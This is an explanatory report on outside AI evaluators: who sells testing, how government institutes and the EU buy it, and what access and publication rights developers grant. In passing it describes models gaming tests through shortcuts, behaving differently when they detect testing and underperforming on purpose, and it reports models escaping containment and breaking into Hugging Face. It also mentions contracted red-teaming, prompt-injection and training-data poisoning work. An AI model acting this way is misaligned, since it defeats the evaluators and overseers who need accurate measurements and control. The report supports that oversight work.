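# Start-ups and small firms as evaluators of AI for safety institutes and AI companies

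## What do outside AI evaluators sell, and who uses them?

Companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their models before release and also invite outside organisations to test them. Several governments have set up testing bodies that also draw on outside help. These outside evaluators include start-ups, charities, a global consultancy and a firm whose main business is labelling data. Some test what a model can do, while others examine whether the company that built it follows its own safety rules. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the policy non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are a few dozen evaluators worldwide.

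*Developers* are the companies that train the models, and *evaluators* are the outside organizations, for-profit or not, that test them. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU AI Office, which oversees the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, is mainly a regulator, but like the institutes, it buys help from evaluators.

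### One job, from question to decision

A developer that has nearly finished a model might hire a security start-up with a dozen staff to find out whether the model would help people carry out cyberattacks. The start-up would be doing an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do.

"Help with cyberattacks" is too vague to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to write down in advance why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure. The start-up decides to test whether the model, working alone with standard hacking tools, can break into a small company's unmonitored network. This test doesn't cover phishing emails or coaching beginners, so the start-up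 can't make claims about either in its final report. The omission matters because performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, as the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reported in the institute's first year.

The developer then gives the start-up access to the model, usually through a connection that lets it send instructions and receive output. The two sides have to agree which version of the model the start-up will test, whether it may train the model further, and whether the safeguards (the measures that make the model refuse dangerous requests) are on. The start-up learns what the model can do if the safeguards are off, and what an ordinary user would get if they are on. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers, so each agreement sets its own terms.

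The start-up then designs the tasks. Older evaluations often treated the model as a chatbot, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). To test a break-in, the start-up needs an *agent*, a model inside software that lets it type commands, read the results and try again with no person in between. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to find a piece of text, the flag, that the tester has hidden in a target computer system. The AI Security Institute uses the format extensively, partly because a computer can score it. Such exercises may measure only a knack for puzzles rather than the ability to attack real systems, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, lists this among the things a reviewer should check. The exercise also has to run in a sealed environment. In August 2026, however, OpenAI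 disclosed that a misconfigured environment had let models reach the public internet during exercises run by Irregular, one of its outside testers.

If the model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the start-up may have given it poor instructions. *Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. The start-up can reword its prompts, give the model better tools or more computation, train it further on similar tasks, or find ways around its safeguards. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. But if the start-up keeps adjusting its set-up on the same tasks it will later score, the model looks stronger than it is. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The start-up can avoid it by using separate tasks for tuning and scoring. The guide's rule of thumb is a handful of items for exploration,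 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. With 60 tasks, the start-up might use 3 to explore by hand, 42 to tune its methods and 15 for the final score, without looking at those 15 until the tuning is over.

Even when the only question is whether the model found the flag, the start-up has to choose what to count. If a model finds a particular flag in one attempt out of five, its average success rate on that task is 20 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Readers need to know which figure the report gives. Staff also have to read the records of what the model did, because it can score by a shortcut, such as finding a solution file left in the test environment, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

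The report gives the result, the settings used and the margin of error, which is wide for a job this size. If the model solves 6 of the 15 final tasks, its score is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 65 per cent. Developers often summarise such findings in a *system card*, the document they publish alongside a new model.

The developer then decides what to do. If a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous ability, the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes require the developer to add further safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer might train the model to refuse hacking requests from the general public, or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting.

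### Red-teaming, audit and assurance

If the developer does train the model to refuse, it then needs to know whether the refusals hold. The start-up's specialists test this by trying to trick the model into helping anyway. This is *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. It takes far more labour than automated testing. The AI Security Institute estimated that a light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report, while one with full expert red-teaming can take several weeks, and red-teamers usually try each scenario only once. The institute therefore planned to run the automated tests first and use expert red-teaming where the results looked worrying.

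Neither the test nor the red-teaming would show whether the developer follows its own rules. That requires finding out whether it ran every test its policy promises, who saw the results, and whether they could have stopped the release. An *audit* answers such questions by examining a company's models, records and practices against stated criteria and reporting a conclusion. Unlike an auditor, an evaluator can explore a model without a set standard.

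*Assurance* is the wider business of giving others justified confidence in a system, whether by tests, audits or certification. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) follows accounting in using "audit" only for checks on a system's outcomes, mostly after its release. Assurance, as the paper uses the term, also covers how people built the system and aims to improve it along the way. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for checks on the process too. Nobody can yet sell a certificate that a frontier model is safe. In its first year, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for that, and in September 2026 both developers and evaluators were still telling NPR that the science fell far short of ensuring that models behave as people intend.

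### The GPT-4 pilot of 2023

People have confused tests with audits since outside AI evaluation began. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that wanted to know whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which some people mistook for an auditor.

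METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and it called its work on both models informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so the team had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the developers what it found. No one had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release the models. The team's access was also limited. In a passage of the GPT-4 system card that METR quotes, OpenAI stated that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI added that a reliable judgement would need new experiments with the final version and with fine-tuning.

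ARC had a question and some tasks, but it tested a different model from the one OpenAI released, could draw out only part of that model's ability, and had no guaranteed role in the release decision. METR's frankness about these limits is good evidence of them, since an evaluator has commercial and reputational reasons to let itself be called an auditor. METR's role has grown since then. According to CNBC (2026), OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor in August 2026 to reconstruct how OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face.

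### What the buyers want

Safety institutes are mainly short of staff. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that funds independent evaluation, argues that CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office have to subcontract or rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. Scale AI, which sells evaluations, made much the same case in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, arguing that without outside testers, governments would have to build costly testing operations that could hardly keep up with demand. Both organisations have an interest in this conclusion, but the institutes' purchases support it. The EU AI Office pays METR for technical assistance on one specialised subject, how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. AISI has a large testing team, so an outside evaluator has to offer something that team lacks.

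Developers use outside evaluators for more varied reasons, which the Frontier Model Forum sorted into three groups in August 2025. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own work, by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. "Robustness" means the evaluator studies the same question with a method it chooses itself, which may expose a blind spot that repeating the original test would miss. "Supplementation" means providing extra help, such as a biologist or hacker whom the developer does not employ, or more people in the busy weeks before a release.

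Developers can also gain credibility from outside evaluators, and this has become more valuable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust among the aims of outside testing. In September 2026, six large American technology companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A contractor who provides extra help, such as writing good biology questions, is useful to a developer even if nobody else reads the results, but an evaluator who lends credibility must be able to publish its findings, including unfavorable ones.

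### Who the suppliers are

The venture-funded start-ups are clearly commercial, but they sell different things. Vals AI builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, for the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), says that its users include developers and large companies choosing between models, and that it has supported the US Department of Commerce. Gray Swan sells red-teaming, some automated and some from a contest in which more than 15,000 people attack models. It also sells software that blocks the attacks. In the company's funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) counts 11 recent system cards that cite Gray Swan.

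Irregular, an Israeli company, specialises in cyber tests and has both government and AI company customers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as users, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the UK government and Anthropic use SOLVE, its framework for assessing cyber risk. Goodfire only partly fits this group. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can support an evaluation but is a different product. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

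Apollo Research now has the same legal form, although press coverage can suggest otherwise. Apollo tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. In October 2026 CNBC listed it with METR and Transluce and said that such evaluators mostly operate as non-profits, but Apollo had announced its change of legal form that January. Until then it had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a non-profit would struggle to meet growing demand, and that it had raised money from investors to build a separate product arm, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of its research and governance work. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* confirms the conversion, so Apollo belongs with the commercial suppliers.

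METR remains a non-profit, and is a US 501(c)(3) charity according to its *Privacy Notice*. Donations fund most of its work. It takes no money from developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them, so it doesn't sell much of what it does. Transluce and SecureBio are also non-profits. Transluce builds tools that developers and governments use to examine models, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. A start-up that wants to charge for similar work has to compete with organisations that may do it for free.

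Two much larger companies, the consultancy Accenture and Scale AI, are also involved. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as *embedded evaluators*, who work within a developer with access much like an employee's. Anthropic will pay for them. Scale AI makes most of its money preparing the data developers use to train their models, but also has a research arm that designs tests. Under its agreement with the US institute (CAISI's predecessor), the two would develop tests together, and any developer could have its models tested at Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government.

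### Which of them are SMEs

European policy often favours small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the EU defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The definition sets no limit on a firm's valuation. Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion in September 2026, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), but that alone would not disqualify it. Investors valued Vals AI at $400 million that August, though CNBC put its staff at roughly 30. A start-up with fewer than 250 staff can also hold far more than €43 million in the bank and still qualify if its turnover is within the limit.

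An evaluator of any legal form can count as an SME, because the EU definition covers any entity engaged in economic activity. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and a paid contract in Brussels, so it could plausibly qualify even though it has no owners and no profits to distribute. Accenture and Scale AI are far too big. Faculty does not qualify either, however few people it employs, because the EU adds its parent company's staff to its own.

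## How do government safety institutes use small firms?

An institute that needs a new test can build it with its own staff, develop it jointly with a contractor, or fund someone else to build it. Small firms earn nothing from the first option, so the institute's choice largely determines how much government work is available to them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way of choosing. It also discusses leaving the work to the AI developer, which costs little and draws on the most expertise but lets a company with a stake in the result design its own test.

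### Build, share or fund

An institute that builds a test in-house protects secrets and stays independent of developers, but the work is expensive and doesn't increase the number of outside evaluators. Joint development brings in specialists and lets the institute watch the work, but coordination takes time. Grants let outsiders experiment and repeat one another's studies, but the institute sees less of how they made the test and may struggle to judge whether it works.

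Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the institute first identify who has the skills, money, model access and security clearance to build the test. Among those candidates, it should look for the quickest one that is independent enough for the harm at stake. It should also ask whether it would notice if the finished test didn't work. A supplier's conflict of interest matters less when somebody else can check the product.

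For biological weapons, the memo recommends choosing testers according to what the institute wants to know. Testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so the memo recommends keeping that work inside government. An institute that only wants to know whether a model helps a novice use public knowledge could run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. This requires biologists but no secrets and little special access, so the memo recommends funding several outside groups, and perhaps requiring developers to build tests as well. It warns against overestimating the need for security clearances, because much biological testing concerns ordinary laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed.

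The memo's criteria are easy to apply to fairness testing, though it gives no example of this. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model ranks identical job applications differently when only the applicant's name changes. The test requires only ordinary access to the model and involves no classified material. The designer has to understand discrimination law and the local job market, but many universities and consultancies do. Anyone can rerun the comparison, so others would soon notice a poor or biased test. These conditions favour outside funding, but they also mean that a small firm would have many rivals. Its position is stronger where expertise is scarce but the material is unclassified, as in much of virology and cyber security.

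The memo's 15 authors include people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and AISI itself, so some work for organisations that would gain from the funding it recommends. SecureBio has since won government contracts for the kind of biology test that the memo recommends outsourcing.

### What the UK has bought

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023. Both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes notices of the contracts it signs. The table shows nine of these contracts. It does not cover all of AISI's spending, and one of the nine is for monitoring risks rather than testing models.

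| Date | Supplier | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Faculty (commercial) | Safety research for the Taskforce | £487,325 |
| September 2023 | Advai (commercial) | Safety research, eight weeks | £122,870 |
| January 2024 | Pattern Labs, now Irregular (commercial) | Cyber evaluation and analysis of safeguards | £195,434, later £293,151 |
| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | New attacks on models, and defences | Almost £460,000 |
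| October 2024 | Smarter Society (SME) | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million |
| November 2024 | Faculty | Threat models for safeguards | £298,630 |
| December 2024 | Frontier Economics (commercial) | Research on request, two years | £3 million |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK (non-profit) | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | Up to £5 million |
| December 2025 | RAND Europe (non-profit) | Monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure | £348,959 |

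The Taskforce chose its early suppliers without competition. DSIT justified this in *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) by stating that only Faculty could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". Faculty was then an independent company and later became part of Accenture. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's contracts database, similarly cites a "unique capability" as the reason for choosing Advai, and describes the work in a single sentence. Pattern Labs also got its first contract without a competition. DSIT (2024) later extended that contract and raised its value by exactly half.

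More details are public about Pattern Labs' second contract. According to PublicTechnology, a trade news site, the company had to write code for new attacks that make a model help with harmful tasks, for defences, and for experiments to test both. The attacks included hiding instructions in material the model reads and contaminating its training data. The company also had to compile requests that a model should refuse. It spent the first month agreeing the scope with AISI's researchers, then delivered work continuously for five months and met one of the researchers every week.

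AISI arranged its chemistry and biology work in a similar way. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* was a tender for help with the institute's tests of knowledge that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. Suppliers would write questions and marking schemes, with detailed guidance from AISI on each item, and find human experts to sit the same tests for comparison. This is joint development, in which the supplier provides scarce experts and AISI decides what to measure.

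From late 2024 DSIT made more use of a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that new firms can join and that the department can invite to compete. In July 2025 it used the list for the largest contract in the table, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (DSIT, 2025), which attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from SMEs. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the score, price for 20 and social value (wider benefits to the community) for 10, so a good specialist could beat a cheaper generalist. The winner, Rethink Priorities UK, is an SME and part of a non-profit research group. Its contract was initially worth an estimated £2.5 million and can double.

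AISI has also wanted suppliers that could take on many kinds of work at short notice. For AISI's £3 million research contract, DSIT (2025) sought one firm to get to know the institute and then carry out projects as needed. The department marked the contract as unsuitable for SMEs and gave it to Frontier Economics, an established consultancy.

Faculty, Advai and Pattern Labs account for about £1.7 million of the roughly £12.3 million in the table, or about a seventh. Some of the rest may have reached other small suppliers through a fund that Smarter Society was running, but DSIT (2025) did not separate Smarter Society's fee from any money the fund paid out. DSIT said AISI needed outside evaluations to "massively increase" the number in its collection.

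Official labels are a poor guide to how much AISI spends on SMEs, and a count based on them would probably be too low. The 2023 notice lists Advai as not being an SME, but when Advai won a contract from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, the FCA's *AI Live Testing Support* (2025) listed it as one. DSIT also listed Pattern Labs as not being an SME in early 2024, before the company had launched publicly.

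Besides filling gaps in its own staff, AISI has said that it wants to stimulate the wider market for safety research, an aim it included in the tender for its *AI Strategic Business Partner*. In January 2025 DSIT proposed a larger scheme, the *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), under which a group of suppliers would share an estimated £19.5 million of work over three years. The work would cover nine areas, from cyber misuse to persuasion and autonomous systems. DSIT invited firms to an online meeting that included a session on how to sell to AISI, but it did not promise to go ahead with the scheme. Even if it did, joining the framework would allow a supplier to compete for work without guaranteeing it any.

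### The EU's €9 million tender

The EU AI Office used one large tender to buy outside help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the budget at €9,080,000, split into six lots. The largest lot, €2 million, covered cyberattack risks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and loss of control each had a lot of €1.8 million. Harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks, which include discrimination, each had a lot of €1.2 million. The remaining €1.08 million was for software and cloud support for testing AI agents. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

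Contractors do much more than run tests. In its call for tenders, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked suppliers on the five risk lots to hold workshops with the AI Office, work out how harm might occur, and set thresholds for concern. The suppliers then have to fit existing public tests into that scheme and write new ones, which are private to the Commission. They also brief the office on new models and incidents, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies when it requests them.

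Few small firms could do all of that alone. A consultant who helps organisations bid for EU contracts advised that those with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, and that any bidder would need to show at least one substantial past project. The winning teams are consistent with this advice. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI (2026) announced that it would lead the CBRN work for three years. FAR.AI and its partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, are non-profits. The subcontractors are GovAI, also a non-profit, and two specialist companies, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. If these six organisations split the full €1.8 million equally, each would receive €100,000 a year, about enough for one experienced employee.

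The AI Office awarded its sociotechnical lot, the closest it has come to buying a fairness test, to Technopolis Group, an established policy consultancy. According to the firm's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), it is working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, a small specialist called Algorithm Audit, two other companies and academics from Leiden and Oxford until the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. A newcomer would have struggled to match that record but could still take part by joining another organisation's team, as FAR.AI did on the manipulation lot, where it is a subcontractor for red-teaming.

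### Scale AI and the US institute

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to test models on its behalf. Until then the institute had dealt with large developers, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and that November the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The arrangement with Scale would let smaller developers have their models tested too.

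A developer could take the jointly written tests once and choose whether to share the results with safety institutes in several countries. Scale AI named mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. None of these requires classified information, so the plan fits Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria, with government helping to design the tests and a private company doing the repetitive work. Scale's announcement included no price and no promise that the institute would buy anything. Scale gained an official endorsement and a reason for developers to come to it. The announcement described only a plan, so it is not evidence that any developer took the tests.

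Scale was already an established company, and the year before, the US Department of Defense had given it a one-year contract to work out how to test large language models.

No developer controlled Scale when the US institute chose it as a tester. Within four months, in June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and became its largest shareholder. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Because Meta trains its own models, a rival that brought an unreleased model to Scale would now be showing it to a company that a competitor almost half owned. A government that appoints a private tester would do well to reserve the right to end the arrangement if the owners change. The US institute also became CAISI in June 2025.

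CAISI has also used other outside evaluators. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit, described its work for the EU as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. Vals AI, a start-up that builds benchmarks for professional work, says it has supported the Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department. Both accounts come from the suppliers, and neither shows how much the department spends on outside testing or whether it opens the work to competition.

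### Grants, bounties and matching schemes

A new evaluator has trouble winning a contract without past work to show, but a grant can fund its first project. DSIT (2025) offered between £50,000 and £200,000 through the AISI Challenge Fund, which was open to SMEs. AISI has also used a bounty, a reward for work that meets a published specification. In November 2024 it offered to pay outsiders for new tests of dangerous abilities and for software that helps models act as agents. A bounty spares a small team the paperwork of a tender, but the team does much of the work before it knows whether it will be paid.

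A grant can help an evaluator build a test that it later adapts for a paying customer. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio is now adapting that test for the European Commission as part of its paid work on the CBRN lot. SecureBio is a non-profit and the fund belongs to the industry rather than to a government, but a start-up could benefit in the same way if it kept the right to reuse what it built.

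The UK also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025. The fund is for new ways of checking all kinds of AI systems, not only the most advanced models.

In the first half of 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that deciding what to test was a large part of the job, because the risks depended on how each organisation used its system. They also found that suitable test data seldom existed beforehand. The customers were businesses using AI rather than developers training it. Small firms may find this market easier to enter, because there are far more of these businesses than developers and they don't have large testing teams of their own. But testing a hospital's chatbot does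 little to prepare a firm to judge whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

### What gets in the way of small bidders

Writing a bid takes days or weeks of skilled work, and most bidders lose. The FCA received 141 tenders for the £280,560 contract it gave Advai in 2025, and assessed seven in the final stage, six of them from SMEs. The contract was worth just under £2,000 per bidder, so a typical bidder that spent more than that on its application could expect to lose money. AISI's cyber and autonomy contract offered much better odds. It attracted 18 bidders and was initially worth £2.5 million, or about £139,000 per bidder. The difference probably reflects how few organisations can test advanced models, and it may shrink as more learn to.

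Security rules depend on the work. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some private staff can get clearances, but large projects with classified material are difficult outside government and impossible for the most sensitive subjects. The requirements in AISI's planned framework were lighter. Suppliers would have to meet Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic protection against online attack, and handle material marked official-sensitive, which is below the secret classifications. A firm of ten people can manage this, though it would have to pay for the certificate and secure systems before it earned anything.

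The contract with RAND Europe, an established research institute, shows other terms that a smaller supplier would face. Under DSIT's *Monitoring AI Adoption and Risks in Critical National Infrastructure* (2025), the supplier must accept the government's standard insurance schedule, though the department asked for no extra cover. The price is fixed, and the department does not pay for additional redrafting if it is unhappy with early versions. The supplier must also arrange an independent check of its work.

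DSIT aims to pay within 10 days of receiving a valid invoice and promises to pay within 30. Suppliers wait longer before they can invoice, because payment depends on finished pieces of work and the department expected only two invoices in six months. DSIT (2026) put the value of the contract at £348,959, so a supplier that spent this evenly over six months would spend about £58,000 a month. If it sent its first invoice after three months and waited another 30 days, it would have spent about £233,000 before it received anything. A large institute can cover that, but a start-up with little in the bank would have to borrow or negotiate a different payment schedule, which DSIT allows bidders to propose.

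Testing also uses a lot of computing power. In another contract, DSIT required the supplier to cover computing costs up to a fixed limit and agreed to reimburse any costs above it. DSIT paid monthly in arrears under that contract, which is easier on a small firm's cash flow.

Liability is harder to plan for because an evaluator may not know what it would owe if it passed a model that later caused serious harm. Thurnherr and colleagues fear that this uncertainty pushes small evaluators into exploitative contracts, and suggest that institutes take on the liability for the first few years. That would help firms that cannot get insurance, but taxpayers would pay for a careless evaluator's mistakes. An institute would therefore need some way of checking the work.

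Ownership of the work may matter most to a firm that wants to grow. DSIT owns everything that RAND Europe produces under its contract and decides whether and how to publish it. The Commission's new tests are private too. The buyers need to keep the questions from developers, but a start-up that writes a test on these terms cannot sell it to anyone else. It gains experience and, if the buyer allows, can name a prestigious customer, but it then has to find another contract. An institute could instead keep the questions secret and let the firm reuse its methods and software, which would give the firm something to sell at little loss to the institute.

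### Free testing and Inspect

AISI tests developers' models for free, so a developer that wants a model's cyber abilities checked can use AISI instead of hiring a start-up. AISI can also draw on classified knowledge that no start-up has. But Scale AI thought in-house government testing was unlikely to keep up with growing demand, and AISI itself pays for outside evaluations.

Thurnherr and colleagues worry about relying too heavily on the institutes. If a government cut its institute's budget and no other evaluators had emerged, testing would suffer badly. They propose that public bodies spend the next two to four years helping outside evaluators get started, then move towards supervising them. AISI could do some of this without ending its free service, by concentrating on tests that require secret information and paying outside evaluators to run the rest.

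Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, handles the routine work of sending tasks to a model, giving it tools, recording what it does and scoring the result. A new firm can use it from the first day instead of spending months writing its own. Thurnherr and colleagues list such tools among the ways to increase the number of evaluators. But Inspect also competes with firms that hoped to charge for similar software, which now have to offer something better than a free, government-backed product.

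There is still paid work around such software. A year after AISI released Inspect, the Commission budgeted €1.08 million for its own system for testing agents, and asked for cloud support and a method for using the system as well as the code. But public bodies are also moving further into this field. In January 2026 the UK government gave notice of a Centre for AI Measurement, which, according to Find a Tender (2026), will speed up the creation of new testing tools and help companies develop and validate assurance products. A start-up that sells general-purpose testing software could end up competing with the government, while one that sells expert judgement or hard-to-write tests has little to fear from the centre.

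## What access and publication rights do AI companies give outside evaluators?

AI developers seldom publish the terms on which they buy evaluations, although governments publish at least some of theirs. Developers' contracts can also stop the evaluator from disclosing the terms. OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025, and one excerpt required the tester to keep the terms of the agreement secret. A small firm that receives such a contract can't easily find out whether a rival got a better one.

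Much more about these rights became public in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing evaluators into their offices. Both had promised that these evaluators would see roughly what an employee sees and would control their own findings. The agreements that followed vary widely in how much of this access and control they provide.

### Short tests under a confidentiality agreement

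Under the older arrangement, an outside evaluator signed a non-disclosure agreement and got a short time to test a nearly finished model. Access improved after the GPT-4 pilot, in which ARC never had the final version. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators of o3, a later model, had received early versions and the final candidates for launch. For GPT-5, evaluators in cyber security and biology could test versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the working text it produces before answering. An evaluator who sees only the answers may not notice that a model is failing a test on purpose.

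Some outside experts reviewed OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside organisations have the equipment and skills to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked the experts to examine its methods and results. They recommended changes over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. Such a review can expose a flaw in the developer's method, but the reviewers depend on the records the developer gives them.

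OpenAI reviewed and approved what evaluators published, checking it for confidential information and factual errors. The contract excerpts define an unreleased model's output as confidential, along with anything the evaluator discovers by using the model. An evaluator that found a serious flaw in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's written permission to tell anyone. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the developer has usually replaced the model.

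OpenAI has given permission to publish in several cases, and it cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review. But published reports can't show how often a developer refused permission, or what an evaluator left out because it expected a refusal.

Like some of the government contracts, OpenAI's excerpts limit what a start-up can do with the tests it devises. The start-up may reuse its work for research and teaching if it gets approval, but it may not reuse it commercially.

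METR had already gone beyond this pattern at Anthropic by late 2025, when it reviewed a pilot version of the company's risk report, which covers the dangers its models might pose. METR received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This access let it judge the company's reasoning as well as its models. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence it couldn't publish.

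### What each level of access can support

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. How much access is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to be able to conclude, and it helps to distinguish three levels of access.

With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends the model instructions and reads its replies, but knows little about how the developer built it. An evaluator who sees the model do something dangerous has shown that it can, but learns much less if it does nothing dangerous, because the model may have lacked the ability, refused to use it or recognised the test. Black-box access may be enough for a minor update to a model that others have already studied.

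*Grey-box* access also gives evaluators a partial view of how the model works and substantial information about it. They might read the chain of thought, use a version without safeguards or see the developer's own test results. They can then tell whether the model can't do something or just won't, which makes a reassuring result more convincing.

*White-box* access lets an evaluator examine the model itself, including the numbers set during training, and comes with comprehensive information about how the developer trained it. The evaluator can train the model further to look for the upper limit of its abilities, or study its inner workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Evaluators need most of this access to check some claims. For example, to confirm that training never rewarded deception, an evaluator has to see how the developer trained the model and what behavior was rewarded.

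Auditing a company's conduct requires speaking to staff and reading internal messages, as well as white-box access. "Employee-level access", a phrase that came into use through both developers' promises, is meant to include such things, but it can leave out parts of the model that white-box access would include.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

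Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still remove certain details, but the evaluator can dispute the removals in public. Reuters named no organisation in the middle tier.

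METR has similar publication rights to the middle tier but much more access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and can only require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This is unusual because it lets METR hear about problems it didn't know to ask about.

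The press reports disagree about what METR can see. NDTV described customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's internal design) as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, also based on Reuters, says instead that Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of the architecture from METR's reports. METR may miss a risk that comes from the architecture if it can't see it, but if Anthropic can only redact those details, METR can still use them to reach a conclusion.

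Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but less power, because it is there by agreement with Anthropic, whereas the law requires banks to admit inspectors.

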